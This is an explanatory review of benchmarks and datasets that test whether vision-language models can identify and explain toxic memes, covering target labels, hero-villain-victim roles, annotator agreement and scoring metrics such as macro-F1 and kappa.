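# Can vision-language models explain why a meme is toxic? Benchmarks for targets, entity roles, background knowledge and emotion

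## What does it mean to test whether a model can explain toxicity?

An internet meme is usually a picture with a short text laid over it, which people copy, alter and pass on. *SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022) notes that the meme's author typically adds the text to an existing image, mainly to be funny or ironic. Some people use memes to attack others, and social media platforms want to find those memes automatically. Researchers now widely use vision-language models (VLMs) for this task, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A benchmark for these models is a fixed collection of memes with reference answers, so anyone can run a model on it and count how often the output matches.

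Toxicity is an umbrella term for hateful, harmful, offensive, abusive and misogynistic content. Each dataset uses a narrower label, and the definitions of these labels do not always agree.

Memes are hard because the attack often lies in the combination of picture and words rather than in either alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a photograph of roses and an insult over a photograph of a skunk. Nobody would object to the caption or the skunk alone. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters* (2025) gives a harsher example using the word "blast", which means a good time next to friends dancing at a party but suggests an explosion next to a man in traditional dress, making the meme a racist stereotype.

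This is much of the reason why benchmarks on explaining toxicity almost always use memes. Simple systems had scored well on several earlier tests of image-and-text models while making little use of the image, and Kiela and colleagues were reacting to this known weakness. Ignoring the image doesn't work when a meme's meaning depends on how the image and text combine. Memes are also short and self-contained, a yes-or-no label is easy to score, and platforms can use the results. They leave a lot unsaid, so there is something to explain. However, a finding about memes may not carry over to videos or comment threads, where viewers get the context in other ways.

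### Verdict, feature and explanation

The appendix of *M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) works through a meme from the Hateful Memes dataset. The picture shows a dog under a rainbow. The caption contrasts the single day of mourning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the month set aside for gay pride, and explains the difference by calling homosexuality the bigger tragedy.

A test could ask a model for three different things here.

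- A **verdict** is a judgement that the meme is or is not toxic. For this meme the verdict is "toxic".
- A **feature** is a property that helps make the meme toxic, such as whom it attacks. Some papers say "dimension" instead. Labelling a feature means answering one such question, with or without a verdict.
- An **explanation** is a statement of why the meme is toxic, and it has to connect features to the verdict. A decent one for this meme would be that it attacks gay people for their sexual orientation by ranking homosexuality as worse than a mass killing.

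Four features have attracted benchmarks of their own. The table fills them in for the example.

| Feature | Question | The 9/11 and Pride meme |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whom does the meme attack? | LGBTQ+ people, and gay people in particular |
| Entity roles | How does the meme cast those it refers to? | The dead of 9/11 as victims denied their due; gay people as villains who get honours they do not deserve |
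| Background knowledge | What must a viewer already know? | What happened on 11 September 2001; what Pride Month is; that the rainbow stands for LGBTQ+ pride |
| Emotion | What feeling does the meme carry? | Contempt and resentment, dressed as grief |

The target is the answer that De Giorgis and colleagues record. The roles and the emotion come from a plain reading of the caption, and another reader could fill them in a little differently. An entity role describes how the meme portrays someone, so the "victims" here are the people who died in the attacks. This is likely to cause confusion, because gay people are the target and could well be called victims of the meme. The caption may also express one emotion and provoke another. The scornful quotation marks around "pride" suggest contempt, but a viewer who shares that contempt may be amused, and a gay viewer may be hurt.

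A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another. A poster for a Pride parade refers to the same group as the 9/11 meme and assumes some of the same knowledge, but it attacks nobody. A model could therefore recognise gay people as the subject of both and still fail to identify which one is hateful. It could also classify the meme correctly for a poor reason, for instance because the word "gay" in a sarcastic caption often came with a hateful label in its training data.

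Some experimental evidence suggests that training a model to explain its verdicts does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in two ways on Hateful Memes. It classified 72.2% of the test memes correctly when trained to give only a verdict, but 67.0% when trained to write an explanation first. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between the two training goals.

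Benchmarks collect explanations as free text, choices among listed options, or entries in set fields. In each format, the explanation is a claim about the meme, and it can be a good one without describing the computation that led to the model's verdict.

### Hateful Memes and MAMI

Many of the images in later benchmarks come from two older collections, which their makers built mainly to test verdicts.

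Facebook AI (2020) announced the Hateful Memes dataset of 10,000 memes in May 2020, along with a public competition offering $100,000 in prizes. Kiela and colleagues defined hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a protected characteristic: race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability or disease. They defined an attack as violent or dehumanising speech, a statement that people are inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate them. Mocking a hate crime also counts.

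The definition has exceptions. A meme may insult a celebrity if the insult does not rest on a protected characteristic, and it may attack a terrorist organisation if it does not equate that organisation with a religion or an ethnic group. An annotator or a model therefore has to know who the people and groups in a meme are before applying the definition. The 9/11 meme falls under sexual orientation, which is a small category. In the set that Kiela and colleagues analysed, 4.9% of the annotated memes attacked people on that ground, compared with 47.1% for race or ethnicity and 39.3% for religion.

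The team started with more than a million images posted in public groups in the United States and reduced them to 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators narrowed these to about 46,000 candidates, partly by removing memes with slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture. For each remaining meme, they looked for a stock photograph that kept the original meaning and used it to rebuild the meme. Other annotators, who had four hours of training in the definition, rated the rebuilt memes.

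The dataset is best known for its *benign confounders*, which annotators tried to make for each hateful meme by minimally changing the image or the text so that the meme was no longer hateful. For the skunk meme, one confounder keeps the caption but replaces the skunk with roses, and another keeps the skunk but changes the caption to a remark that skunks have a particular smell. A model that has only learned to associate certain words or pictures with hate will classify the original correctly but mistake the confounder for hate. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that the organisers also added confounders to later test sets, chosen because an existing model, VisualBERT, misclassified them.

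In the original test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the pairing of image and text, 10% are hateful through the text or the image alone, 20% are harmless copies with a new image, 20% are harmless copies with a new text, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. An ideal classifier that read only the captions would fail on the harmless memes that reuse a hateful caption, but it could in principle reach 80% because those make up only a fifth of the set. Although no real text-only system came near that in 2020, a high score on this test is weaker evidence of joint reading than the design suggests. The caption of the 9/11 meme, for example, would be an attack over almost any photograph.

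The other common source of images is MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification), a 2022 competition on memes that express hatred of women. Fersini and colleagues gathered memes from sites such as Twitter, Reddit and Imgur, and released 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them misogynous. Three annotators labelled each meme, and the majority label was used. They also assigned misogynous memes to one or more of four types: shaming, stereotype, objectification or violence. These types give more detail than a yes-or-no label, but they identify only the kind of attack, not how the meme makes it.

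### Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. On the Hateful Memes test set, where guessing gives 50%, Kiela and colleagues measured 84.7% for trained but non-expert people and 69.5% for their best model. A model given only the text scored 62.8%, and models given only the image scored under 53%. Models have improved since then, and in September 2026 Xu and colleagues listed several trained open models at 80 to 81%. They left out closed models such as OpenAI's because safety filters may block replies to very harmful memes, so their table does not show how well the strongest systems do.

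Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. Suppose 10 memes in 100 are toxic and a model calls all 100 harmless. Its accuracy is 90%, and it has found nothing. The F1 score guards against this by looking at one class at a time. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of items the model correctly puts in the class, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly puts there, and $FN_c$ the number it misses. Then

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

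and *macro-F1* is the plain average over all $C$ classes:

$$\text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c$$

The model that labels every meme harmless gets an F1 of about 0.95 on the harmless class and 0 on the toxic class, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. Macro-F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, which matters a lot for features, since some targets or roles appear only a few times.

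Macro-F1 is informative on balanced data too. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MAMI *zero-shot*, meaning without training or worked examples for the task, and it reached 61.8% accuracy and 57.4% macro-F1. With equal numbers of misogynous and harmless memes, a gap like that arises when a model favours one answer and makes most of its mistakes on the other class. In the 2022 competition, the best system reached a macro-F1 of 83.4% and the median team 67.9%.

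The third measure concerns the people who supply the answers. If two annotators label the same memes, some of their agreement is luck. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If each annotator calls half the memes hateful, $p_e$ is 0.5, and agreement on 84% of the memes gives a kappa of 0.68.

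That is about the level Kiela and colleagues found for hatefulness, 0.684, which they call moderate. For MAMI, Fersini and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators, and found 0.577 for whether a meme is misogynous but only 0.337 for the type of misogyny. So people who agree that a meme is misogynous may still disagree about what kind of misogyny it is, and the reference answers may be least reliable for the detailed questions that test explanation. Debatable labels also make scores harder to interpret. Trained people match the Hateful Memes labels 84.7% of the time, so a model that scores a few points lower may be losing some of those points because of the labels.

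### Why anyone wants the reasons

A platform might not need explanations if a model's verdicts were always correct. The MAMI results show that systems were far from that in 2022, and they also show the kind of mistake an explanation could expose. Of the 500 harmless memes in the test, 109 were misclassified by at least three quarters of the teams, compared with only 12 of the 500 misogynous ones. Many of the 109 contained words such as "kitchen" or "dishwasher", or a close-up of a woman, and some were feminist memes that quoted a sexist line to reverse it.

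A human moderator who receives such a meme with only the label "misogynous" has to analyse it from scratch. If the label comes with the reason that the meme orders women back to the kitchen, the moderator can compare that claim with the meme and see that the explanation reverses the joke's meaning. Xu and colleagues argue that verdict-only detection is of limited practical use because it explains so little, and that explanations can assist human moderation. This help depends on the explanation being right, since a fluent but wrong one could lead a tired moderator to a bad decision.

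Online services in the European Union also have a legal reason to explain their moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is listed as in force by EUR-Lex (2026). Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires hosting services to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote the users' content, or suspend their accounts, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automated means. It must also name the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The duty has covered online platforms of every size since February 2024, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023).

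For a rule against hate speech, the explanation that Article 17 requires comes close to a list of features, although the article does not mention targets or roles or require a model to write the explanation. If a platform removed the 9/11 meme, it could name "hate speech" as the ground. To explain why the meme falls under that ground, it would have to say which group the meme attacks and how the comparison with 9/11 does so. Users may then complain, and Article 20 requires platforms (most small firms are exempt) to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means", so a person has to be able to follow the reasoning at that stage.

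Platforms might want a model to draft these statements because there are so many of them. The European Commission's public database had, at one count, received about 3.7 billion statements in six months, covering all kinds of content, not only memes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not contain the content that platforms moderated, so researchers who want to check a stated reason against a meme have had to build their own collections.

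## Can models tell whom a meme attacks?

Since 2021, researchers have published meme datasets that label the target, but they define "target" differently: as a type of entity, a protected characteristic, a named person or group, or sometimes any group the meme mentions. A good score on one dataset is therefore only weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

### Types, characteristics and names

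Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, gathered 3,544 memes about COVID-19, mainly through Google Image Search, and called the collection HarMeme. Their annotators labelled each meme as very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. They then sorted the 1,249 harmful memes by type of target:

- **Individual** (582 memes): a person, usually a celebrity such as Donald Trump.
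- **Organisation** (75): a group with a particular purpose, such as a company or a political party.
- **Community** (327): people who share an attribute such as religion, gender identity or country of origin.
- **Society** (265): the general public, for memes that promote conspiracies or hate crimes.

A HarMeme target is whoever the meme could harm, even if the meme doesn't attack them. Harm is broader than hate. It includes defamation and emotional disturbance, and it can affect people or companies with no protected characteristic. One meme compares news channels such as CNN and ABC with China to suggest that they practise censorship. Pramanick and colleagues count it as harmful to the channels, but not as hateful or offensive. The "society" label extends harm to the public, which a meme may harm without attacking, for example by spreading a false story about vaccines.

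Annotators agreed more on the type of target than on harmfulness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.797 against 0.695. In MAMI, the reverse was true. So detailed labels can be reliable if the options are easy to tell apart. Reaching 0.797 took practice, though, as kappa for the target was only 0.373 in a trial on 200 memes.

A follow-up paper, *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), renamed this collection Harm-C and added Harm-P, which contains 3,552 memes about US politics with the same kinds of label. It also introduced a classifier of the same name. The classifier uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, to turn the picture and caption into lists of numbers that represent their content. It then adds the faces and objects in the picture, and labels such as "Joe Biden" or "US election" from a Google image service, because these supply context that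 the meme leaves out. From the combined result, one part of the network predicts how harmful the meme is and another predicts the type of target.

MOMENTA identified the correct target type for 78.0% of the harmful test memes in Harm-C and 78.5% in Harm-P. People scored 87.6% and 90.6%, while always answering "individual" would give 46.6% and 56.5%. In macro-F1, MOMENTA scored 69.7% and 68.8%, against 82.0% and 72.7% for people. These results date from when teams trained a separate classifier for each task, and they don't measure what a current VLM can do.

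These results are also less reliable than they look. The target tests had only 124 and 170 memes, so MOMENTA's 2.1-point accuracy lead over the next-best system on Harm-C amounts to about three memes. Only seven of the 124 Harm-C memes attack organisations, but that class counts for a quarter of the macro-F1 score. Every meme in the target tests was harmful, so the tests didn't measure whether a classifier could tell if a meme had a target at all.

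These classifiers probably learned more about topics than about attacks. When Pramanick and colleagues trained MOMENTA on one collection and tested it on the other, its macro-F1 for targets fell to about 58% in both directions. In HarMeme, "trump" is the most characteristic word of memes that target individuals and "china" of those that target communities, and a text-only model predicted the correct target type 69.4% of the time. The HarMeme team examined their best classifier with LIME, which estimates which parts of an input drive a prediction, and found that Trump's face had contributed to its classifying a harmless meme as very harmful.

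A 2021 competition at the fifth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 5) added two labels to Hateful Memes, one for the protected category under attack and one for the type of attack, such as dehumanising a group or calling it inferior. In their own earlier analysis, Kiela and colleagues had allowed a meme to attack several protected categories but gave it only one type of attack. Labels like these stay close to the definition of hate speech. They show that an attack is based on religion, for example, but not which religion, and they leave out attacks on politicians and companies unless those attacks draw on a protected characteristic.

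In *DISARM*, Sharma, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) labelled the specific people, organisations and communities that each harmful meme in Harm-P attacks. They call these targets "victims". In the paper's worked example, a meme accuses the Clintons of getting relatives into government posts. An annotator first lists everyone the meme refers to: Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton, the White House, Donald Trump and the Democrats. The annotator then marks the Clintons and the Democrats as targets, and Trump and the White House as harmless references.

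This separates being attacked from being mentioned, unlike the HarMeme types. It is also harder for people. Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.48 before their answers were reconciled and 0.64 afterwards, compared with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for target type in Harm-P.

The resulting dataset, Ext-Harm-P, has 4,446 pairs of a meme and an entity, and the meme attacks the entity in 1,594 of them. A classifier has to decide whether the meme in each pair attacks the entity. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier on entities it had seen in training, entities it had never seen as targets, and entities it had never seen at all. It beat ten other systems by several points of macro-F1 in all three tests. However, for each real target, the training data includes two entities that are not targets, which the team took from a word list because they resembled the meme's text. This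 is a weakness because some may not appear in the meme at all, and a classifier can reject those without learning to tell an attack from a mention.

*MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) introduces PrideMM, the last of these older datasets. It contains 5,063 memes, posters and infographics about the LGBTQ+ movement, collected from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Five annotators labelled the images for hate, stance towards the movement and humour, and labelled the target of the 2,482 hateful ones. The target types are individual (249 images), organisation (298), community (1,164) and "undirected" (771). "Undirected" covers abstract topics and vague targets such as an unspecified "you", so almost a third of the hateful images have no specific target. Agreement on the target (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.68 in the trial to 0.81 in the final phase.

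A "community" target in PrideMM can be a group other than LGBTQ+ people. Only 1,696 images in the whole dataset oppose the LGBTQ+ movement, so at least 786 of the hateful ones support it or are neutral. Some of these presumably attack its opponents. The annotation guidelines give J.K. Rowling as an example of an individual target and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A as an example of an organisation.

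### Why the labels do not translate

The table shows labels for two memes under these schemes. The first is the 9/11 and Pride meme. The second, from Sharma and colleagues, portrays Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, as biased against Canadians and tolerant of killings by Muslims. Sharma and colleagues describe it as attacking Trudeau directly and harming Canadians and Muslims indirectly. The other labels come from a plain reading of each scheme's rules. The Trudeau meme would not be in PrideMM because it is off topic.

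| Kind of label | 9/11 and Pride meme | Trudeau meme |
|---|---|---|
| Type of entity (HarMeme, Harm-P) | Community | Individual |
| Protected category (Hateful Memes) | Sexual orientation | Religion, or none |
| Named target (Ext-Harm-P) | Gay people | Justin Trudeau |
| Type of entity (PrideMM) | Community | Individual |

A target's name can usually be converted into a type. For example, gay people are a community and Trudeau is an individual. A type can't be converted back into a name, because "community" could mean any group. Protected categories are harder to derive from the other labels. Whether the Trudeau meme has one depends on whether the annotator thinks it attacks Muslims as well as Trudeau, which the labels "individual" and "Justin Trudeau" don't show. A model that answers "Trudeau" could therefore be right under one scheme but miss the part of the meme that a hate-speech rule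 covers. *HarmTrace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had to re-annotate memes from PrideMM, MAMI, Hateful Memes and Harm-C to get one set of answers for all of them.

Researchers still use the older collections, but often with altered labels. HVVMemes relabels HarMeme by the roles that memes give to people and groups. *MemeTAG* (2026) reduces HarMeme's labels to hateful and non-hateful, which drops the targets and ignores the original distinction between harm and hate. *ExPO-HM* (2025) turns the PrideMM target types into a multiple-choice question for VLMs and defines "community" as LGBTQ+ communities or groups, although the original guidelines also allow other social, ethnic and cultural groups. Annotators following those guidelines would label a hateful meme about Christians who oppose Pride as "community", but no option in the multiple-choice question would fit it well.

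### A group that is mentioned is not always a target

The largest recent dataset of Arabic hateful memes shows that models are far from identifying the kind of attack, and that target labels can easily end up marking mentions rather than attacks. In *AHA-MEMES*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected about 71,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter, used the model Gemma-3-12B to find likely hateful ones, and chose 5,000 memes for three native speakers to annotate. The annotators applied a definition of hate close to the one in Hateful Memes and judged 1,850 memes hateful. They labelled each of these with one or more types of attack: mocking, incitement, dehumanisation, slurs, contempt, inferiority, exclusion or "other".

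Agreement was very high for the verdict (kappa 0.91) and good for the type of attack (0.75). The models did far worse on the second task than on the first. The table gives results on the 1,000 test memes.

| System | Macro-F1, verdict | Hateful memes found | Macro-F1, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on AHA-Memes | 76.8% | 65.6% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 71.1% | 45.7% | 34.0% |
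| MARBERTv2 (text only), trained on AHA-Memes | 70.9% | 59.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 64.3% | 31.8% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 62.8% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, zero-shot | 49.9% | 10.4% | 27.1% |

The untrained models mostly erred by failing to flag hateful memes. Kmainasi and colleagues examined the memes that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed and found that it had read the dialect and recognised the image correctly, but had treated implicit attacks on a sect, a religion or women as humour or satire.

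The fine-grained scores do not measure attack types alone, because their ten labels include humour and sarcasm for harmless memes. Some types are also very rare, and only three test memes call for excluding a group. But rarity doesn't explain every problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the label "mocking", which the prompt defined as ridiculing a target group and listed among the hateful types, to 465 test memes. Its accuracy and recall when asked separately whether each meme was hateful imply that it called only about 197 of the same memes hateful. It must therefore have labelled at least 268 memes both as mocking a group in a hateful way and as not hateful.

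The labels for *whom* a meme attacks are much weaker than those for how it attacks. They are silver labels, meaning model-generated labels that nobody checked. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced them for the 5,000 memes and about 66,000 others, along with labels for dialect, emotion and other properties. It was told to list every group that a meme refers to, depicts, addresses or implies, "regardless of hatefulness". Among the 66,000 extra memes, it found 9,726 that mention gender or sex but only 580 that are hateful for any reason, so in more than 9,000 memes the gender or sex label cannot be the target of a hateful attack.

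Under this scheme, a poster for a Pride parade and the 9/11 meme would get the same label. The label would also be imprecise, since the list of groups has an entry for gender or sex but none for sexual orientation. A category can also hide who is attacking whom. One meme in the dataset contrasts Kuwaitis in 2020, who say that Egyptians are there to serve them, with Kuwaitis in 1990, the year Iraq invaded their country. A note beside it lists both Kuwaitis and Egyptians as targets. The label "nationality" covers both groups but doesn't show that the meme uses Kuwaitis' contempt for Egyptians to mock Kuwaitis.

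### Ten versions of the same meme

Suppose a model catches 80% of hateful memes about women but only 60% of those about Jews. It may be worse at recognising antisemitism, or the memes about Jews in the dataset may use more irony. An ordinary dataset can't show which explanation is right, because its memes about different groups also differ in wording, images and style of attack.

For *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by making their own memes. They reviewed about 800 meme templates, kept 500, and built a base meme from each. They then rewrote every base meme for each of ten target communities: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. This gave 5,000 memes, 3,350 of them hateful. Two experts labelled the base memes independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84.

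The base memes also cover 25 rhetorical mechanisms, which the team calls "functionalities", following earlier test suites for text. They fall into five groups:

- **Visual formats**, such as a stereotype about shopping in a familiar meme layout.
- **Disguised text**, such as the colour codes for white and black in place of the names of racial groups.
- **Composition and visual metaphor**, such as a diagram that stands for a claim about people.
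- **Implied meaning**, such as a pledge not to oppose a group, followed by the news that it is "opposite day".
- **Harmless contrasts**, such as a joke at the expense of people who hate the group.

The argument for this design is easiest to see in a formula. Let $c(m,t)$ be 1 if the model gives the right verdict on base meme $m$ in its version for target $t$, and 0 otherwise. The difference in accuracy between targets $a$ and $b$ over $M$ base memes is

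$$\Delta(a,b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[c(m,a) - c(m,b)\bigr]$$

Each term compares two versions of the same meme, with the same joke, layout and mechanism but a different target. If nothing else changes, a consistent gap must come from how the model handles the change of target. In Hateful Memes, the two averages would cover different memes, so $\Delta$ would mix the effect of the target with every other difference between the two sets of memes.

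The swap sometimes changes slightly more than the target group. One base meme has a version about women who went shopping and bought another tote bag, and a version about men who bought another gaming mouse. The stereotype would make no sense if the object stayed the same, so the two versions differ in object as well as group. A label may also fit some targets better than others. Another researcher checked 200 memes and agreed with 188 of the labels. They thought that two memes labelled hateful, one about Jews and one about men, criticised institutions for neglecting those groups and did not attack the groups themselves.

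Comparisons between mechanisms are less reliable than comparisons between targets. Different mechanisms use different base memes, about 20 each on average, so a low score for one mechanism may partly reflect the particular jokes in its memes. The test set is also effectively smaller than 4,500 memes, because they come from only 450 base memes.

### What FBHM found

Bhaskar and colleagues gave each model the definition of hate from Hateful Memes and asked whether each meme was hateful. They tested three open VLMs as released, after training on Hateful Memes, and after training on MAMI. They also ran two OpenAI models zero-shot. The table shows macro-F1 on FBHM.

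| Model | Zero-shot | Trained on Hateful Memes | Trained on MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.0% | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.5% | 41.4% | 42.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.8% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.2% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.4% | – | – |

These scores are very low. Two thirds of the test memes are hateful, so flipping a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 48.6%, and calling every meme hateful would give 40%. Pixtral came close to calling every meme hateful, as its accuracy was 65.4%, almost exactly the share of hateful memes. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74.1% on Hateful Memes after training on it, and 80.2% on MAMI after training on MAMI.

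The results only partly support the team's conclusion that models learn shortcuts from the older datasets instead of learning to reason about memes. Training on Hateful Memes or MAMI did not help models on FBHM, but models without that training scored just as badly, so shortcuts from those two datasets can't be the main cause of the low scores. FBHM is also hard by design, with disguised words in many hateful memes and hostile-sounding words in many harmless ones. The two OpenAI models are small versions of 2025 systems, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

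Qwen3-VL-8B scored roughly 40 to 50% for each of the ten target communities, even with 32 worked examples in its prompt. Its average is low because it did badly on all of them, rather than on just one or two. Scores could still differ by several points between communities, which would matter to the people concerned.

The differences between mechanisms were much larger. With the same 32 examples, versions of Qwen3-VL-8B were right on only 24 to 36% of the harmless contrasts and called most of them hateful. Many of these memes defend a group or mock those who hate it. A platform that relied on such a model would take down posts by the people its rule was meant to protect.

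The largest cluster of false alarms came from harmless memes with jumbled letters and capitals. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini made the same mistake. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the jumbling hides the friendly tone but leaves the group's name readable, and that the name then leads the model to flag the meme. If they are right, the models had trouble telling a meme that mentions a group from one that attacks it, a distinction that the silver labels in AHA-Memes do not record.

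The models missed hateful memes when the attack was indirect. Some memes hid the attack in colour codes or algebra. One announces a good member of the targeted group and adds that $B^2$ is less than $4AC$, the condition under which a quadratic equation has no real solutions. The joke is presumably that no such person is real. Others used the "opposite day" device or presented an insult as sympathy.

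The team also trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations while its weights stay fixed. Training them on 500 FBHM memes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the remaining memes from 46.0% to 72.8%. Implied meaning remained difficult, with accuracy no higher than about 68%.

None of this tests whether a model can identify whom a meme attacks. The target and mechanism of every meme in FBHM are known, but the model only has to answer "hateful" or "not-hateful". Its answers can show that the verdict changes with the target, but not whether the model would name the right group. A model could classify all ten versions of a meme correctly while giving a false reason for each.

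Bhaskar and colleagues investigated what drives their best steered model's answers by covering parts of the picture or the text in 200 memes and checking whether the answer changed. For 42 of the 50 hateful memes that the model had caught, covering any single part did not change the answer, which they take as a sign that the model combines picture and text. But the same was true of 31 of the 50 harmless memes that it had wrongly called hateful, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the model has understood the attack.

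## Can models tell who is cast as hero, villain or victim?

A target label records whom a meme attacks, but memes also name people to defend or praise them. *Findings of the CONSTRAINT 2022 Shared Task* (Sharma, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes a meme that accuses the Republican Party of caring little about women, minorities and the poor. It names women to defend them, while many memes in MAMI name women to demean them. A list of the groups named in each meme would not capture this difference, but entity roles would, because the first meme casts women as victims and the Republican Party as the villain.

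The same people can also have different roles in different memes. Another meme in the CONSTRAINT paper casts Jill Stein and the Green Party as villains who took bribes from the rich. A meme in *Characterizing the Entities in Harmful Memes* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) casts them as heroes because of their feminist views.

*Large Scale Narrative Analysis of Multimodal Memes* (Peh, Hee and colleagues, 2026) groups memes by their targets and by the sentiments and opinions they express. Sentiment can separate a hero from a villain, but it may not separate a hero from a victim, because a meme can be sympathetic to both.

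The three roles come from the study of stories. *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3* (2022) cites the folklorist Vladimir Propp for the idea that a good story needs all three, with the hero defeating the villain to get justice for the victim. In that paper, the language model GPT-3 could identify the hero, villain or victim in news articles, film plots and political speeches when asked directly. Memes are harder because they are much shorter and rarely tell the whole story.

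The role a meme gives someone does not determine whether the meme is toxic. A meme that casts a politician as a villain may be ordinary satire, and one that casts a mass murderer as a hero may be toxic without vilifying anyone.

### HVVMemes

For the CONSTRAINT 2022 competition, Sharma and colleagues relabelled 6,933 of the HarMeme memes about COVID-19 and US politics and called the result HVVMemes. Three annotators listed the people, groups, organisations, places and products that each meme refers to, and gave each one a role. A later competition used the same scheme, and the page for CheckThat! Lab's *Task 4* defines the roles as follows:

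- **Hero**: the meme presents the entity in a positive light and glorifies its actions.
- **Villain**: the meme associates the entity with traits such as wickedness, cruelty or hypocrisy.
- **Victim**: the entity suffers because of what someone else does.
- **Other**: the entity is none of these.

Annotators had to take the viewpoint of the meme's author, so gay people would be labeled villains in the 9/11 and Pride meme. When a meme was ambiguous, they chose "other", which also covers neutral mentions. One ambiguous meme shows Donald Trump with a mask and could be condemning his reluctance to wear one or just making fun of his looks.

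| Role | Entities | Share | Agreement after consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 488 | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| Villain | 2,388 | 23.6% | 0.64 |
| Victim | 951 | 9.4% | 0.49 |
| Other | 6,307 | 62.2% | 0.78 |

The agreement scores are not kappas. Annotators could list different entities, so Sharma and colleagues defined their own measure for each role:

$$a = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i}$$

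Here $N$ is the number of memes. For a given role, $I_i$ is 1 if at least two annotators assigned the role to the same entity in meme $i$, and $Z_i$ is 1 if at least one annotator assigned it to any entity. A score of 0.49 for victims means that at least two annotators agreed on a victim in about half of the memes where anyone saw one.

This measure is lenient in that it doesn't correct for chance and counts a single shared entity as full agreement, even if the annotators disagree about all the others. The scores in the table were also calculated after a consolidator had helped settle disputes. Before that, annotators working independently often disagreed about who the victim was or whether there was one, and agreement on victims was only 0.21 for the COVID-19 memes and 0.24 for the politics memes.

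### What a score of 58.67% means

The competition gave each system a meme and a list of its entities, and the system had to assign a role to each entity. Unlike the annotators, the systems did not have to find the entities themselves. Nine of the 105 registered teams submitted results.

The best system reached a macro-F1 of 58.67% by combining the predictions of several language and image models, and used a face detector to recognise celebrities. The third-placed system scored 55.24% from the text alone, so most of the best system's performance was possible without the image. It handled the task as a multiple-choice question about the text and combined three language models with a sentiment classifier.

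To see how good these scores are, consider a system that always answers "other". By the paper's count, the test set has 1,084 entities, of which 49 are heroes, 273 villains, 95 victims and 667 "other". The system is right for 667 of them, an accuracy of 61.5%. Its F1 for "other" is

$$F1_{\text{other}} = \frac{2 \times 667}{2 \times 667 + 417} \approx 0.76$$

because it wrongly puts the remaining 417 entities in that class. Its F1 for each of the other three roles is 0, so its macro-F1 is about 0.76 / 4, or 19%.

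The test set may have been larger than this count suggests. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 recall and accuracy figures fit a set of about 2,430 entities, 79% of them "other". Always answering "other" would then give a macro-F1 of 22%. With either test set size, the systems from the two lowest teams, at just under 24%, had learned almost nothing about roles. The winning system was well above the baseline but far from reliable.

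### Where later systems improved

The 2023 paper introduced a system called VECTOR. It gives DeBERTa, a language model, the meme's text, the entity's name, an automatically generated description of the picture and the names of any recognised faces. It then adds features from the image and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that links related concepts. The table compares VECTOR's F1 scores with those of three simpler systems trained on the same memes.

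| System | Hero | Villain | Victim | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VECTOR | 41.2% | 54.4% | 47.9% | 89.0% | 58.1% |
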